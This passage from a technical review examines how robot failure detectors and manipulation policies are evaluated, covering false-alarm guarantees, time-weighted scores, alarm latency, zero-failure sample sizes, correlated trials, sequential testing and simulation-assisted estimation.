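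The bound does not limit missed failures, because it is calculated only from successful episodes. A detector that ignores the camera and picks 5% of episodes at random would meet the same 5% limit, yet it would raise an alarm in only about 5% of failed episodes. Suppose 200 of 10,000 insertions jam. The limit allows an average of 490 false stops among the 9,800 good insertions, whether the detector catches all 200 jams or none.

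The bound also covers only successful episodes that resemble the earlier ones, and a small test can hardly show whether it holds. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to handle cables in a data centre. They used seven normal episodes to set the threshold, then tested on seven other normal episodes and nine failures. At a permitted false-alarm rate of 15%, their best detector passed 88% of normal episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across different ways of dividing the episodes. With only seven normal episodes in the test, one extra false alarm changes the rate by 14 points.

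### Giving credit for early alarms

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER in three simulated tasks and two real ones. In the real tasks, a Franka arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape and a mobile robot pushed a chair to a target position. They provoked failures by changing conditions such as block size or the twist of the rope. They set the thresholds with 50 successful episodes per simulated task and 10 per real task.

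They also introduced a score called timestep-wise accuracy (TWA), which gives less credit for late alarms:

$$\text{TWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i \in \text{caught}}\left(1-\frac{t_i}{T}\right) + \text{TNR}\right]$$

Here $F$ is the number of failed episodes, $t_i$ is the time of the first alarm in episode $i$, $T$ is the maximum length of an episode, and TNR is the share of successful episodes without an alarm. A detector scores 0.5 if it raises an alarm at the start of every episode or never raises one. It also scores 0.5 if it raises an alarm in every failed episode and no successful one, but only at the last step.

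FIPER's average TWA was 0.65, compared with 0.60 for the best earlier method. Without the time weighting, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes) was 0.78, compared with 0.69. The result depended heavily on the threshold and on whether an alarm required one score or both to cross it.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | False stops | Average alarm time, as a share of maximum length | TWA |
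|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores, band over time | 72% | 16% | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Both scores, constant threshold | 59% | 13% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Both scores, separate threshold for each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Either score, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.59 |

The guarantee on false stops doesn't cover the rule with the highest TWA. That rule allows a certain false-alarm rate at each step, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of steps. With 50 independent steps and a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, 92% of successful episodes would have an alarm. Real scores change gradually, so the rate is lower, but it is still 35% in the table.

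The guarantee applies in principle to the band and the constant threshold when both scores must cross, since two scores can't both cross more often than either one alone. Their false-stop rates still exceed the average permitted rate of 5.5%. One reason is that the tests included successes under changed conditions. The researchers also used the same episodes to train the novelty score and set its threshold, which the proof doesn't allow. In addition, ten episodes can't guarantee a rate below one in eleven. The researchers chose each method's threshold type and window length by its TWA across the test tasks, so the published figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

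Methods with similar TWA can differ widely in cost. Suppose the rates in the table applied to 10,000 insertions with 200 jams, and the cell lost €12 for each missed jam and €0.10 for each false stop. The band would miss 56 jams and cause 1,568 false stops, costing €829. The separate thresholds would miss 18 jams and cause 3,430 false stops, costing €559. These totals assume that every alarm comes early enough to save the housing, which TWA doesn't measure.

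Another problem is that failed episodes often last longer than successful ones, because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. Römer and colleagues found that scores added up over the whole episode worked best in tasks where failures lasted much longer. Such scores partly measure how long the episode has lasted, so a tester should also compare the detector with a simple timer that raises an alarm once an episode has lasted longer than nearly all successful ones.

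### Disagreement between two copies of a policy

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, used the same time-weighted score for policies that can do many tasks. These policies start from random numbers and turn them into a movement in small steps, following a learned velocity at each step. The researchers fine-tune two copies of a policy on the same data in a different order and compare their velocities:

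$$u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1}\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\,\bigl\lVert v_1(x_\ell)-v_2(x_\ell)\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the unfinished movement at step $\ell$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two copies' velocities, and $s_\ell$ is the progress from 0 to 1. With ten steps the weight rises from 0 to 9, so disagreement about a nearly finished movement counts most. The detector averages the result over several random starts and over both choices of which copy produces the unfinished movement. As with other ensembles, a high value suggests that the policy lacks training data for the situation.

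| Test | Balanced accuracy | TWA |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T (simulated) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| LIBERO-Plus (simulated) | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Franka FR3 arm, three tasks | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The real arm placed a bowl on a plate, stacked bowls and put a Lego brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan in the background. Across all tests, the detector raised no alarm in 81% of successful episodes. Given its balanced accuracy, this means it caught about 63% of failures. The best earlier method had a balanced accuracy of 0.64.

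FIPER's average TWA was higher, but it came from different tasks and policies, so a plant can't use the two papers' averages to tell which detector is better. FIPER's entropy score by itself had a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in the 2025 tests but only 0.61 in these.

### Timing from the start of a failure

In these tests, an early alarm is one that comes early in the episode. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead measures from the start of the failure. The researchers tested detectors on four tasks, two in simulation and two with artificial tissue on a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. The test contained 320 failed episodes, covering 20 kinds of failure, and 80 successful ones. For half of the failures, the researchers averaged the start times marked by three people. For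 the other half, which they had induced in simulation, they kept the original times. An alarm counted as a catch only if it came at or after the marked start.

Their detector uses a world model, a network that learns from successful demonstrations how the view should change after a given series of commands. The score rises when the actual view is improbable under this model. They set the thresholds with 19 successful episodes per task and a permitted false-stop rate of 5%, as in the example above.

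The detector caught 95.6% of failures with a camera on the robot's wrist, but only 46.2% with a fixed camera. With the wrist camera, it raised a false alarm in two of the 80 successful episodes. For example, it caught 18 of 20 insecure grips on a needle with the wrist camera and none with the fixed camera. FIPER's entropy score, which the researchers adapted for comparison, caught all 20 of these grips but none of 20 cases in which the needle slipped.

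The researchers induced 230 of the failures, for example by displacing tissue or freezing the camera picture. The other 90 happened without interference. The wrist-camera detector missed three induced failures and eleven natural ones. A test using only induced failures would therefore have given a catch rate of 98.7%, compared with 87.8% for natural failures.

The average delay from the start of a failure to the alarm, including computing time, was 0.98 s. This average covers only the failures that the detector caught, and two of the tasks ran in a simulation about five times slower than real time. The delays on the real robot are therefore more informative.

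| Failure on the real robot | Caught, wrist camera | Average delay | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip on tissue lost | 10 of 10 | 0.07 s | 0.01 s |
| Tissue fixed in place | 10 of 10 | 0.34 s | 0.39 s |
| Tissue displaced | 9 of 10 | 1.06 s | 1.63 s |
| Stray needle in the scene | 10 of 10 | 1.18 s | 1.75 s |
| Shunt (a small tube) misaligned | 8 of 10 | 1.58 s | 0.81 s |
| Shunt displaced | 10 of 10 | 0.93 s | 0.79 s |
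| Gripped shunt drifts sideways | 10 of 10 | 0.25 s | 0.17 s |
| Camera picture frozen | 9 of 10 | 1.70 s | 1.97 s |

For four of the eight kinds of failure, the standard deviation of the delay is larger than the average delay, so some alarms came much later than average. Whether a delay matters depends on how soon harm follows. A surgeon may have several seconds to deal with a stray needle, but a tissue tear could be complete before the alarm sounds.

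### Changed conditions and long tasks

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested how well a detector works when deployment differs from the episodes used to build it. They started from SAFE, an earlier detector trained on a policy's internal activations from episodes labelled as successes or failures. They added episodes with extra objects or reworded instructions, both for training the detector and for setting its threshold. They tested it on a real Franka arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and other changes.

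The added episodes helped, but the absolute results were much less encouraging. The researchers scored the alarms with F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

| Detector | F1 with the policy π0 | F1 with the policy π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm in every episode | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

With π0, raising an alarm in every episode gave a better F1 than either detector. This is partly because F1 doesn't count successful episodes that are correctly left alone, so constant alarms score well when more than half the episodes fail. The figures are also averages over nine settings, including some that no plant would choose because they allow false stops in most successful episodes. The study's ROC-AUC is also limited to those nine settings. Constant alarms score 0 on it instead of the usual 0.5, so its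 values are not comparable with other AUROCs.

SAFECAST also doesn't restore the conformal guarantee. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that performance may still fall under changes that the added episodes don't include.

False alarms are also harder to avoid in long tasks, because the score has to stay below the threshold for thousands of steps in a successful episode. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that combines a world model with a network that processes the whole episode up to the current step.

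| Simulated tasks | Average steps | Foresight, balanced accuracy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Foresight's advantage was largest on the longest tasks. But the researchers chose the permitted false-stop rate that gave each method its best balanced accuracy. That rate was 20% for Foresight on BEHAVIOR-1K. Across four combinations of arm and policy, using a ReactorX-200 arm and a Franka arm, Foresight's AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.93.

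Zhang and colleagues had only a final label of success or failure for each episode, so they couldn't measure the delay between the start of a failure and the alarm. In a long task, it may be unclear when a failure begins. In one of their examples, a robot has to pick up a toy lion and then a toy banana. One policy misses the lion and never recovers, while another picks up the banana and then goes back for the lion. When the researchers trained the detector on a policy called ACT and tested it on π0.5, which sometimes recovers like this, its balanced accuracy was 0.52, hardly better than chance. They suggest that the detector may have mistaken recoveries for failures. A plant that updates its policy should therefore test the detector again, even if the task and cameras stay the same.

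### Stated confidence in success

A vision-language-action model turns pictures and a written instruction into motor commands. Some of these models can also supply a probability, and a plant could use that probability to decide whether to start a task. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) studied whether such probabilities match actual success rates. The models they tested express each command as a series of tokens, for example one for each direction of movement and one for the gripper. They averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and treated the result as the chance that the whole task would succeed.

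Zollo and Zemel test this convenient assumption. A token's probability describes only the next command, so a robot's first movement can have a high probability in a task that the robot later fails. An average can also hide one low-probability token. If six tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the gripper token has 0.30, the average is 0.86, even though the robot may be about to drop the part.

They tested four models (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) in simulation, with no real robot. They mostly used the confidence before the first movement, which can help to refuse a risky task but can't respond to a hand that appears halfway through. They found that some command dimensions were overconfident and others underconfident, so they corrected each one separately:

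$$\tilde{c} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sigma(\alpha_d\, p_d + \beta_d)$$

Here $\tilde{c}$ is the corrected confidence, $D$ is the number of dimensions, and $p_d$ is the probability of the chosen token in dimension $d$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the researchers fit $\alpha_d$ and $\beta_d$ on separate episodes. They also reworded the instruction in several ways and averaged the resulting confidences, which consistently reduced the calibration error.

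In the assembly cell, a withdrawal costs €0.10 and a scrapped housing €12, so the arm should withdraw when the chance of failure is above 0.8%, provided that withdrawing saves the housing. The stated confidence therefore has to be accurate around 99.2%. Being able to tell 60% confidence from 80% is of little use there, though it may be enough for a household robot that can ask for help.

Some researchers use "calibration" in a weaker sense. Römer and colleagues, studying flow-based policies, measured it by whether tasks with higher uncertainty had lower success rates. The rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.71, depending on the policy. Ranking tasks by uncertainty is useful for deciding which ones need more demonstrations, but even if the rank correlation were perfect, a controller could not infer from the uncertainty alone whether the chance of failure is 1% or 40%.

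### Task failure, harm and the time that remains

All of these studies score whether a detector or a confidence value predicts task failure, not harm. An arm can fail harmlessly by putting a bowl beside the plate, or insert the pin successfully while squeezing the worker's finger. If engineers label that insertion as a success and use it to set the threshold, its high score can raise the threshold above the scores of similar injuries. A single such episode is enough to do this with 19 episodes and a 5% limit. Engineers should check the successful episodes for near misses and contacts before they set a threshold.

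An alarm time given as a share of episode length doesn't show how much time is left to prevent damage. An alarm 30% of the way through an average episode comes after 76 steps in LIBERO-Long and 2,567 steps in BEHAVIOR-1K. At 30 steps a second, those are 2.5 s and 86 s. Neither figure shows whether the alarm came in time unless we also know when the damage would have occurred.

The time-weighted score can rank the wrong detector higher. Suppose an episode can last up to 20 s, and in 100 episodes a hand would be crushed after 10 s. Detector A raises an alarm after 9.7 s in 95 of these episodes, and detector B after 8.5 s in 80. If both have the same false-stop rate, A has the higher TWA, because its credit for failures is 0.49 and B's is 0.46. But if the arm needs 0.7 s to become safe, A's alarms come too late to prevent any injuries, while B's can prevent 80.

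The scores also don't depend on what happens after the alarm. A detector with a perfect score could still trigger a stop that leaves a needle in the tissue or a hand trapped under the gripper. Huang and colleagues say their method doesn't address recovery.

For a safety decision, an alarm should count only if there is enough time left to act on it:

$$t_{\text{harm}} - t_{\text{image}} > d_{\text{compute}} + d_{\text{stop}} + d_{\text{settle}}$$

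Here $t_{\text{harm}}$ is when harm would occur if the arm carried on, and $t_{\text{image}}$ is when the camera takes the picture that pushes the score over the threshold. Computing time runs from that picture to the stop signal, and stopping time from the signal until the arm stands still. Settling time then lasts until the arm and the part have stopped swinging or, if the fallback includes backing off, until the hand is free. The in-time rate is the share of hazardous episodes in which an alarm meets this condition and the fallback prevents the harm. A missing or late alarm counts as a miss.

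### A timeline in milliseconds

Computing times from the study of flow-based policies show how much this condition can change a comparison. On the real arm's episodes, comparing two copies of the policy added 89 ms to each calculation, and comparing four added 251 ms. The reported ratios imply that the policy alone takes about 170 ms, so the totals are about 260 and 420 ms.

The other times below are illustrative. The cell's arm takes 100 ms to react to a stop signal and 300 ms to brake, and the part swings for another 100 ms.

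| Event | Two copies | Four copies |
|---|---|---|
| A gloved hand enters the arm's path | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| The camera takes the decisive picture | 150 ms | 150 ms |
| The computer sends the stop signal | 410 ms | 570 ms |
| The arm starts to brake | 510 ms | 670 ms |
| The arm stands still | 810 ms | 970 ms |
| The part stops swinging | 910 ms | 1,070 ms |
| The part would hit the hand | 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms |

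The arm has 850 ms left after the decisive picture. With two copies it needs 760 ms, so the alarm is in time by 90 ms. With four copies it needs 920 ms, so the alarm is 70 ms too late. In the study, four copies had a higher balanced accuracy than two, 0.78 against 0.73, so a plant that looked only at accuracy would choose the detector whose alarm comes too late in this episode. A version that needs less computation compares the policy with a slightly altered copy of itself. It takes about 200 ms in total but has an accuracy of 0.68. When it raised an alarm, it would leave a margin of 150 ms, but it would probably be wrong more often.

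The plant can also slow the arm down. At half speed, braking takes about 150 ms instead of 300 ms, so even the version with four copies would need only 770 ms and would be in time. The separation distance allows for the same delays by keeping the arm further from the person.

How soon an alarm comes also depends on the computer that calculates the score. Ward and colleagues calculated every score more than nine times a second, but they used an Nvidia H100, a processor for data centres. Zhang and colleagues list the delay of large world models as a limitation of Foresight. Testers should therefore measure computing time on the machine that the plant will install, while it is also running the policy, and report the slowest cases as well as the average.

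An average delay isn't enough to calculate the in-time rate. If nine alarms come after 100 ms and one after 8 s, the average is 890 ms, but nine of the ten may be in time. A more useful report gives the share of hazards with an alarm within 100 ms, 200 ms and so on, so that each plant can apply its own stopping time. If harm followed a failure after 1,000 ms and the arm needed 500 ms to stop and settle, an alarm would have to come within 500 ms. In Huang and colleagues' tests on the real robot, the average delay was that short for three of the eight kinds of failure.

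Engineers can find out when harm would have occurred by staging episodes with a rubber hand and letting the arm continue after the alarm, at a force that doesn't damage the equipment. A force sensor in the hand records the contact. A stop can come early enough and still fail, for example if the gripper loses power and drops the part on the hand, so engineers should then repeat the episodes with the fallback switched on and check that the hand stays free or that the arm releases it.

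The test also needs a rule for alarms that come before the hazard. An alarm set off by a shadow 15 s before a hand appears would count as in time only by accident, but an alarm that sounds as the worker starts to lean forward may be the most useful kind. Huang and colleagues report alarms before the marked start of a failure separately, which avoids crediting accidental alarms but also gives no credit for useful predictions. For the cell, the engineers could mark the first movement towards the arm as the start of the hazard and count any earlier alarm as a false stop. They would have to mark it from the video without seeing the scores, because anyone who knows when the alarm sounded can easily find a movement that seems to explain it.

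## How many trials a safety claim needs

Suppose engineers stage 20 episodes with a rubber hand, and the alarm comes in time in all of them. A detector that misses one hand in ten would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time, so 20 episodes are far too few to support a claim about injuries. The number needed depends on whether the engineers want to claim that one detector is better than another, that a detector's miss rate is below a limit, or that the whole cell is safe enough. The claim about a miss rate involves the simplest arithmetic, and the other two build on it.

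### Hazards with no misses

If a detector misses a share $p$ of independent hazards, the chance that it catches all of $n$ hazards is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a miss rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, engineers need enough hazards to push this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, testers need 299 hazards without a miss (298.1, rounded up). For a limit of 0.1%, they need 2,995. Since $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, the limit after $n$ hazards without a miss is roughly $3/n$, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

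| Hazards, none missed | Miss rates of this size or more are ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, which would also depend on what the engineers knew before the test.

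A good detector can easily fail this test. One that misses 0.5% of hazards meets the 1% limit, but has only a 22% chance of catching 299 in a row. One that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance. Engineers can instead allow one miss, which raises the number of hazards needed to 473, but they have to decide this before they start. Repeating the test until the detector passes makes it too easy to pass. A detector that misses exactly 1% of hazards passes a single test 5% of the time, but has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the possibility that developers have already tuned a system to pass.

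A worker who steps in during the test can hide failures, as in logs of ordinary work. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) derives the same formula for deciding when software may act without a person's approval, but states that the formula limits only the failure rate under human review.

Even a low miss rate can create a substantial risk over a year. At 0.12 hands an hour, the detector in the cell from the earlier examples has to detect 480 hands in a 4,000-hour year. If it has a 0.1% chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one miss that year is 38%.

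### Failures per hour

The same reasoning works for time. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses it for driverless cars, with kilometres in place of hours. If $\lambda$ is the highest tolerable failure rate, the required failure-free time is

$$T \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Showing that a system meets the upper limit for performance level d, one dangerous failure per million hours, takes about 3 million failure-free hours. That is 342 years for one machine running day and night, or 749 years for a cell that runs 4,000 hours a year. A thousand such cells would need nine months, if they all have the same hardware, software and conditions. Strictly, a software update would restart the count.

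Engineers can shorten this by measuring separately how often perception fails and how often obstacles appear. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) combines a limit on each. In the cell, engineers might count 120 hands in 1,000 hours. If they divide the permitted 5% error equally between the two limits, the true rate could be as high as 0.143 hands an hour. The detector would then have to miss fewer than one in 143,000 hands, and showing that would take about 530,000 staged hands without a miss.

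A machine that presents a dummy hand once a minute would take just over a year to complete 530,000 trials, whereas waiting for 530,000 real hands to appear would take over 4 million hours. Using the dummy assumes that dummy and real hands are equally hard for the detector to recognise.

### Episodes in the same scene

These numbers apply to independent hazards. Twenty episodes with the same glove, lamp and housing are not independent, because a glove that causes a detector error once will probably cause another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also lists shared operators and continuous operation as reasons robot trials may be correlated.

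The correlation $\rho$ between two outcomes in the same scene is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With $m$ episodes per scene, $N$ episodes carry about as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 400 episodes in 20 scenes and a correlation of 0.3, this is 400/6.7, or about 60. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a similar example from medicine, where 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 per person, are worth only about 48 if the correlation is 0.6.

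Repeating episodes in the same scene soon stops helping. However many episodes the engineers run, each scene provides no more information than $1/\rho$ independent episodes, so these 20 scenes provide no more than 67 would. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) describes the same limit for human ratings.

If the detector misses no hands in 400 episodes, the upper limit on its miss rate is 0.75% when all the episodes are treated as independent, but 4.9% when they are treated as equivalent to only 60 independent episodes. Engineers rarely know in advance how correlated the episodes are, and the correlation can differ between scenes, so *Model validation in machine learning* advises treating the number of independent groups as the main sample size. With 20 scenes, the upper limit is 14%, and it applies to the share of scenes in which the detector would miss at least one of 20 hands.

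### A benchmark of random shelves

In *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) built a physical benchmark around this problem. A random generator sets the contents of the twelve compartments of an IKEA Kallax shelf, so there is no fixed set of scenes. In the experiments, six compartments stayed empty and the rest got doors or drawers from a pool of up to 82 inserts. Any laboratory can rebuild a scene from its number, but developers don't know beforehand which scenes will come up.

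The score has three levels. The researchers average repeated attempts at one task, then the tasks in a scene, then the scenes. A shelf with many doors, or a door that a robot tried ten times, therefore doesn't dominate the result. If $K$ is the number of scenes and $J$ the number of attempts per task, the variance of the score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma^2 + B/J}{K}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the robot's true success rate between scenes and $B$ is the noise between attempts in the same scene. More attempts reduce only the second term, while more scenes reduce both.

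Suppose a robot has one task per scene and succeeds in 80% of attempts on average, with $\sigma^2 = 0.048$ and $B = 0.112$. The correlation within a scene is then $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+B)$, or 0.3 as before.

| 400 attempts divided into | Standard error of the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 scenes, 20 attempts each | 5.2 points |
| 100 scenes, 4 attempts each | 2.8 points |
| 400 scenes, 1 attempt each | 2.0 points |

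But building scenes takes time, so one attempt per scene isn't always the fastest plan. If building a scene takes 20 times as long as an attempt, the best number of attempts per scene is $\sqrt{20B/\sigma^2}$, which is about seven here.

To compare two robots, testers can also use some of the same scenes for both. If a scene is equally hard for both robots, its difficulty cancels in the difference between their scores. With a share $s$ of the scenes in common, the number of scenes per robot needed to detect a true gap $\delta$ is

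$$K \ge \frac{2(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\left[(1-s)\,\sigma^2 + B/J\right]}{\delta^2}$$

Gläßer and colleagues accept a 10% chance of declaring a difference where none exists ($\alpha$) and a 20% chance of missing a real one ($\beta$), so the factor before the square bracket is about 12.4. In the example above, with seven attempts per scene, detecting a gap of ten points takes 80 scenes per robot if the robots share none, 50 if they share half, and 20 if they share all of them.

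The researchers present sharing half the scenes as a practical compromise, though they say the right share depends on the cost of rebuilding scenes. They don't recommend sharing every scene, because developers could tune a robot to scenes they know in advance.

The benchmark trials used a Hello Robot Stretch 3 and a Boston Dynamics Spot with an arm, in laboratories in two countries. The robots had to open doors and drawers by at least 10 cm. The study included 568 attempts, but only six to eight scenes for each robot and task. About 150 attempts with Spot took one person three days.

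| Task | Spot | Stretch | Gap | Detectable gap, different scenes | Detectable gap, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | 71.1% | 18.0% | 53.1 points | 33.3 points | 25.6 points |
| Drawers | 87.9% | 63.5% | 24.4 points | 23.2 points | 18.3 points |

Spot did better than Stretch at both tasks, but the difference was barely detectable for drawers, where the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4.2 to 44.6 percentage points. The results depended heavily on the choice of scenes. Spot opened 65.0% of the drawers in one subset and Stretch opened 70.7% in another, so a tester who saw only those two results would have wrongly ranked Stretch above Spot.

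One researcher built the shared scenes in both laboratories, so the study doesn't measure how much results vary when different teams follow the same instructions. The benchmark also relies on laboratories to report their own results honestly. It scores whether the robot completes its task, not the quality of the robot's uncertainty estimates, and no person reaches into the shelf. A plant could adapt the method by choosing the glove, the lamp and the direction of the hand at random, and counting misses instead of successes. Misses should be rare, which would make the normal approximation behind the formula for $K$ poor, so the plant should use the zero-failure bound with one hazard per scene.

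### Stopping a comparison early

When two rob policies have very different success rates, testers can often see the difference after a few trials. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, while distinguishing 30% from 80% takes far fewer. Testers who don't know the size of the gap can't choose the right number of trials in advance. They also can't run an ordinary significance test after every trial and stop when the result is significant, because each repeated test is another chance to find a difference that is due to luck.

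Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed STEP, a test for comparing two policies that lets the tester check the results after every trial. The tester sets a maximum number of trials, say 50 of each policy, and a permitted chance of finding a difference when the policies are equally good, say 5%. STEP spreads the 5% evenly, so the allowance grows by 0.1 percentage points with each trial. Before the first trial, it works out which pairs of success counts would justify stopping after one trial of each policy, after two, and so on. It includes as many pairs as it can while keeping the chance of a false finding within the allowance accumulated so far, whatever success rate the two policies share.

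The researchers applied it to recorded trials to see when it would have stopped.

| Comparison | Success rates | Maximum trials per policy | Trials per policy at the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Folding a towel, short and long training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, more and less clutter | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
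| Putting a carrot on a plate, two models | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |

The two undecided comparisons would need an estimated maximum of 500 trials if the true rates equal the observed ones. The reported saving of up to 32% is relative to other tests that allow early stopping. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed a total of 392 trials per policy, while the slowest alternative needed 578.

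STEP accepts only success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extended early stopping to graded scores with a method called N-SCORE, which works like a series of bets. The tester starts with €1 and bets part of the money on the new policy before each pair of trials. If the bet is half the money, €1 becomes €1.50 if only the new policy succeeds and €0.50 if only the old one does. If the new policy is no better, the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most one in 20, so the tester can stop there and declare it better with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. A tester who bets half the money each time passes €20 after eight wins in a row.

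On five real tasks with a budget of 500 trials, N-SCORE with partial credit needed 286 trials, compared with 376 for STEP with success or failure only. But with partial credit, the claim is about partial scores rather than success rates. For cutting an apple, comparing partial scores gave a result after 29 trials per policy, while comparing success rates never did.

Ranking many policies takes more trials, because seven policies make 21 pairs and each pair is another chance for error. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) directs trials to particular pairs and passes the error allowance of settled pairs to the others. This took up to 50% fewer trials than dividing the allowance equally. The paper also applies the method to RoboArena, a project in which many laboratories test the same policies. After 5,106 trials of seven policies, the method could establish only that five of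 them beat the sixth and that the sixth beat the seventh. The average scores of the top five ranged from 0.40 to 0.46. RoboArena's leaderboard method ranked all seven, but the order changed as more data arrived.

All three methods assume independent trials. If testers run one policy in the morning and the other in the afternoon, they may stop early because of a difference in sunlight rather than a difference between the policies. Even with early stopping, comparing detectors that rarely miss can take many trials. In a test of fixed size with the usual 5% error and 80% power, distinguishing miss rates of 0.1% and 0.2% takes about 23,500 hazards per detector. That is roughly eight times as many as it takes to show that a perfect detector misses less than 0.1%.

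### Adding simulation to a few real trials

Simulated trials are cheap but biased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate the bias by repeating each real trial in simulation. One version of their method, SureSim, calculates

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)$$

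where the first term is the average score in $N$ extra simulations and the second is the average difference between the real score $Y_i$ and the simulated score $f_i$ in $n$ pairs. If a robot scores 80% in 700 extra simulations, and 65% in 60 real trials whose simulated twins score 75%, the estimate is 70%. Random pairing keeps the estimate unbiased even with a bad simulator, but a bad simulator makes it imprecise.

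The researchers tested robots that picked up about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used 60 pairs and compared SureSim's confidence intervals with those from real trials alone.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
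| π0, three positions | −0.05 | None |

The second and third rows differ only in that the researchers left out the hardest starting position. Without it, the simulated scores no longer predicted which real trials would go well. The method saves trials only if the differences $Y_i - f_i$ vary less than the real scores do, which requires a correlation above 0.5 when real and simulated scores vary equally. In a check with up to 50,000 simulations, adding more than about 5,000 did not narrow the intervals further, because extra simulations don't reduce the uncertainty from the 60 differences.

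A simulator can rank policies well without helping in this way. The learned simulator in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) predicted the success rates of six RoboArena policies with a correlation of 0.983. But this correlation is between six averages, and SureSim depends on agreement on single trials. The result also doesn't carry over to other simulators. The one Badithela and colleagues started from in *AnyRank* had a correlation of 0.05 across six RoboArena policies.

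Rare hazards are the worst case for this method. Suppose the simulator has no gloves of the colour that the cell's vision system fails to detect. The simulated arm then never hits a gloved hand, however many simulations the engineers run. If the 60 real trials contain no such glove either, the simulated and real results match in every pair, and the estimated miss rate is zero. But 60 matching pairs rule out only a disagreement rate of 4.9% or more, so the engineers can't claim a miss rate below 0.1%, even with a million simulations.

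### Oversampling rare hazards

Engineers can also make a rare hazard common in the test and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. With plain random sampling, estimating a failure probability of one in a million to within about 10% takes 100 million runs. Importance sampling draws cases from a distribution $q$ that contains more failures than the true distribution $p$, and gives each failure a weight:

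$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]$$

Suppose 1% of the hands in the cell wear a reflective glove, and the engineers use the glove in half of 1,000 staged episodes. Each gloved episode gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each bare-handed episode gets 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. If the detector misses 25 gloved hands and no bare ones, the estimated miss rate is 25 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.05%. If the engineers had instead used the glove in 1% of the episodes, they would have staged about ten gloved hands and probably seen at most one miss.

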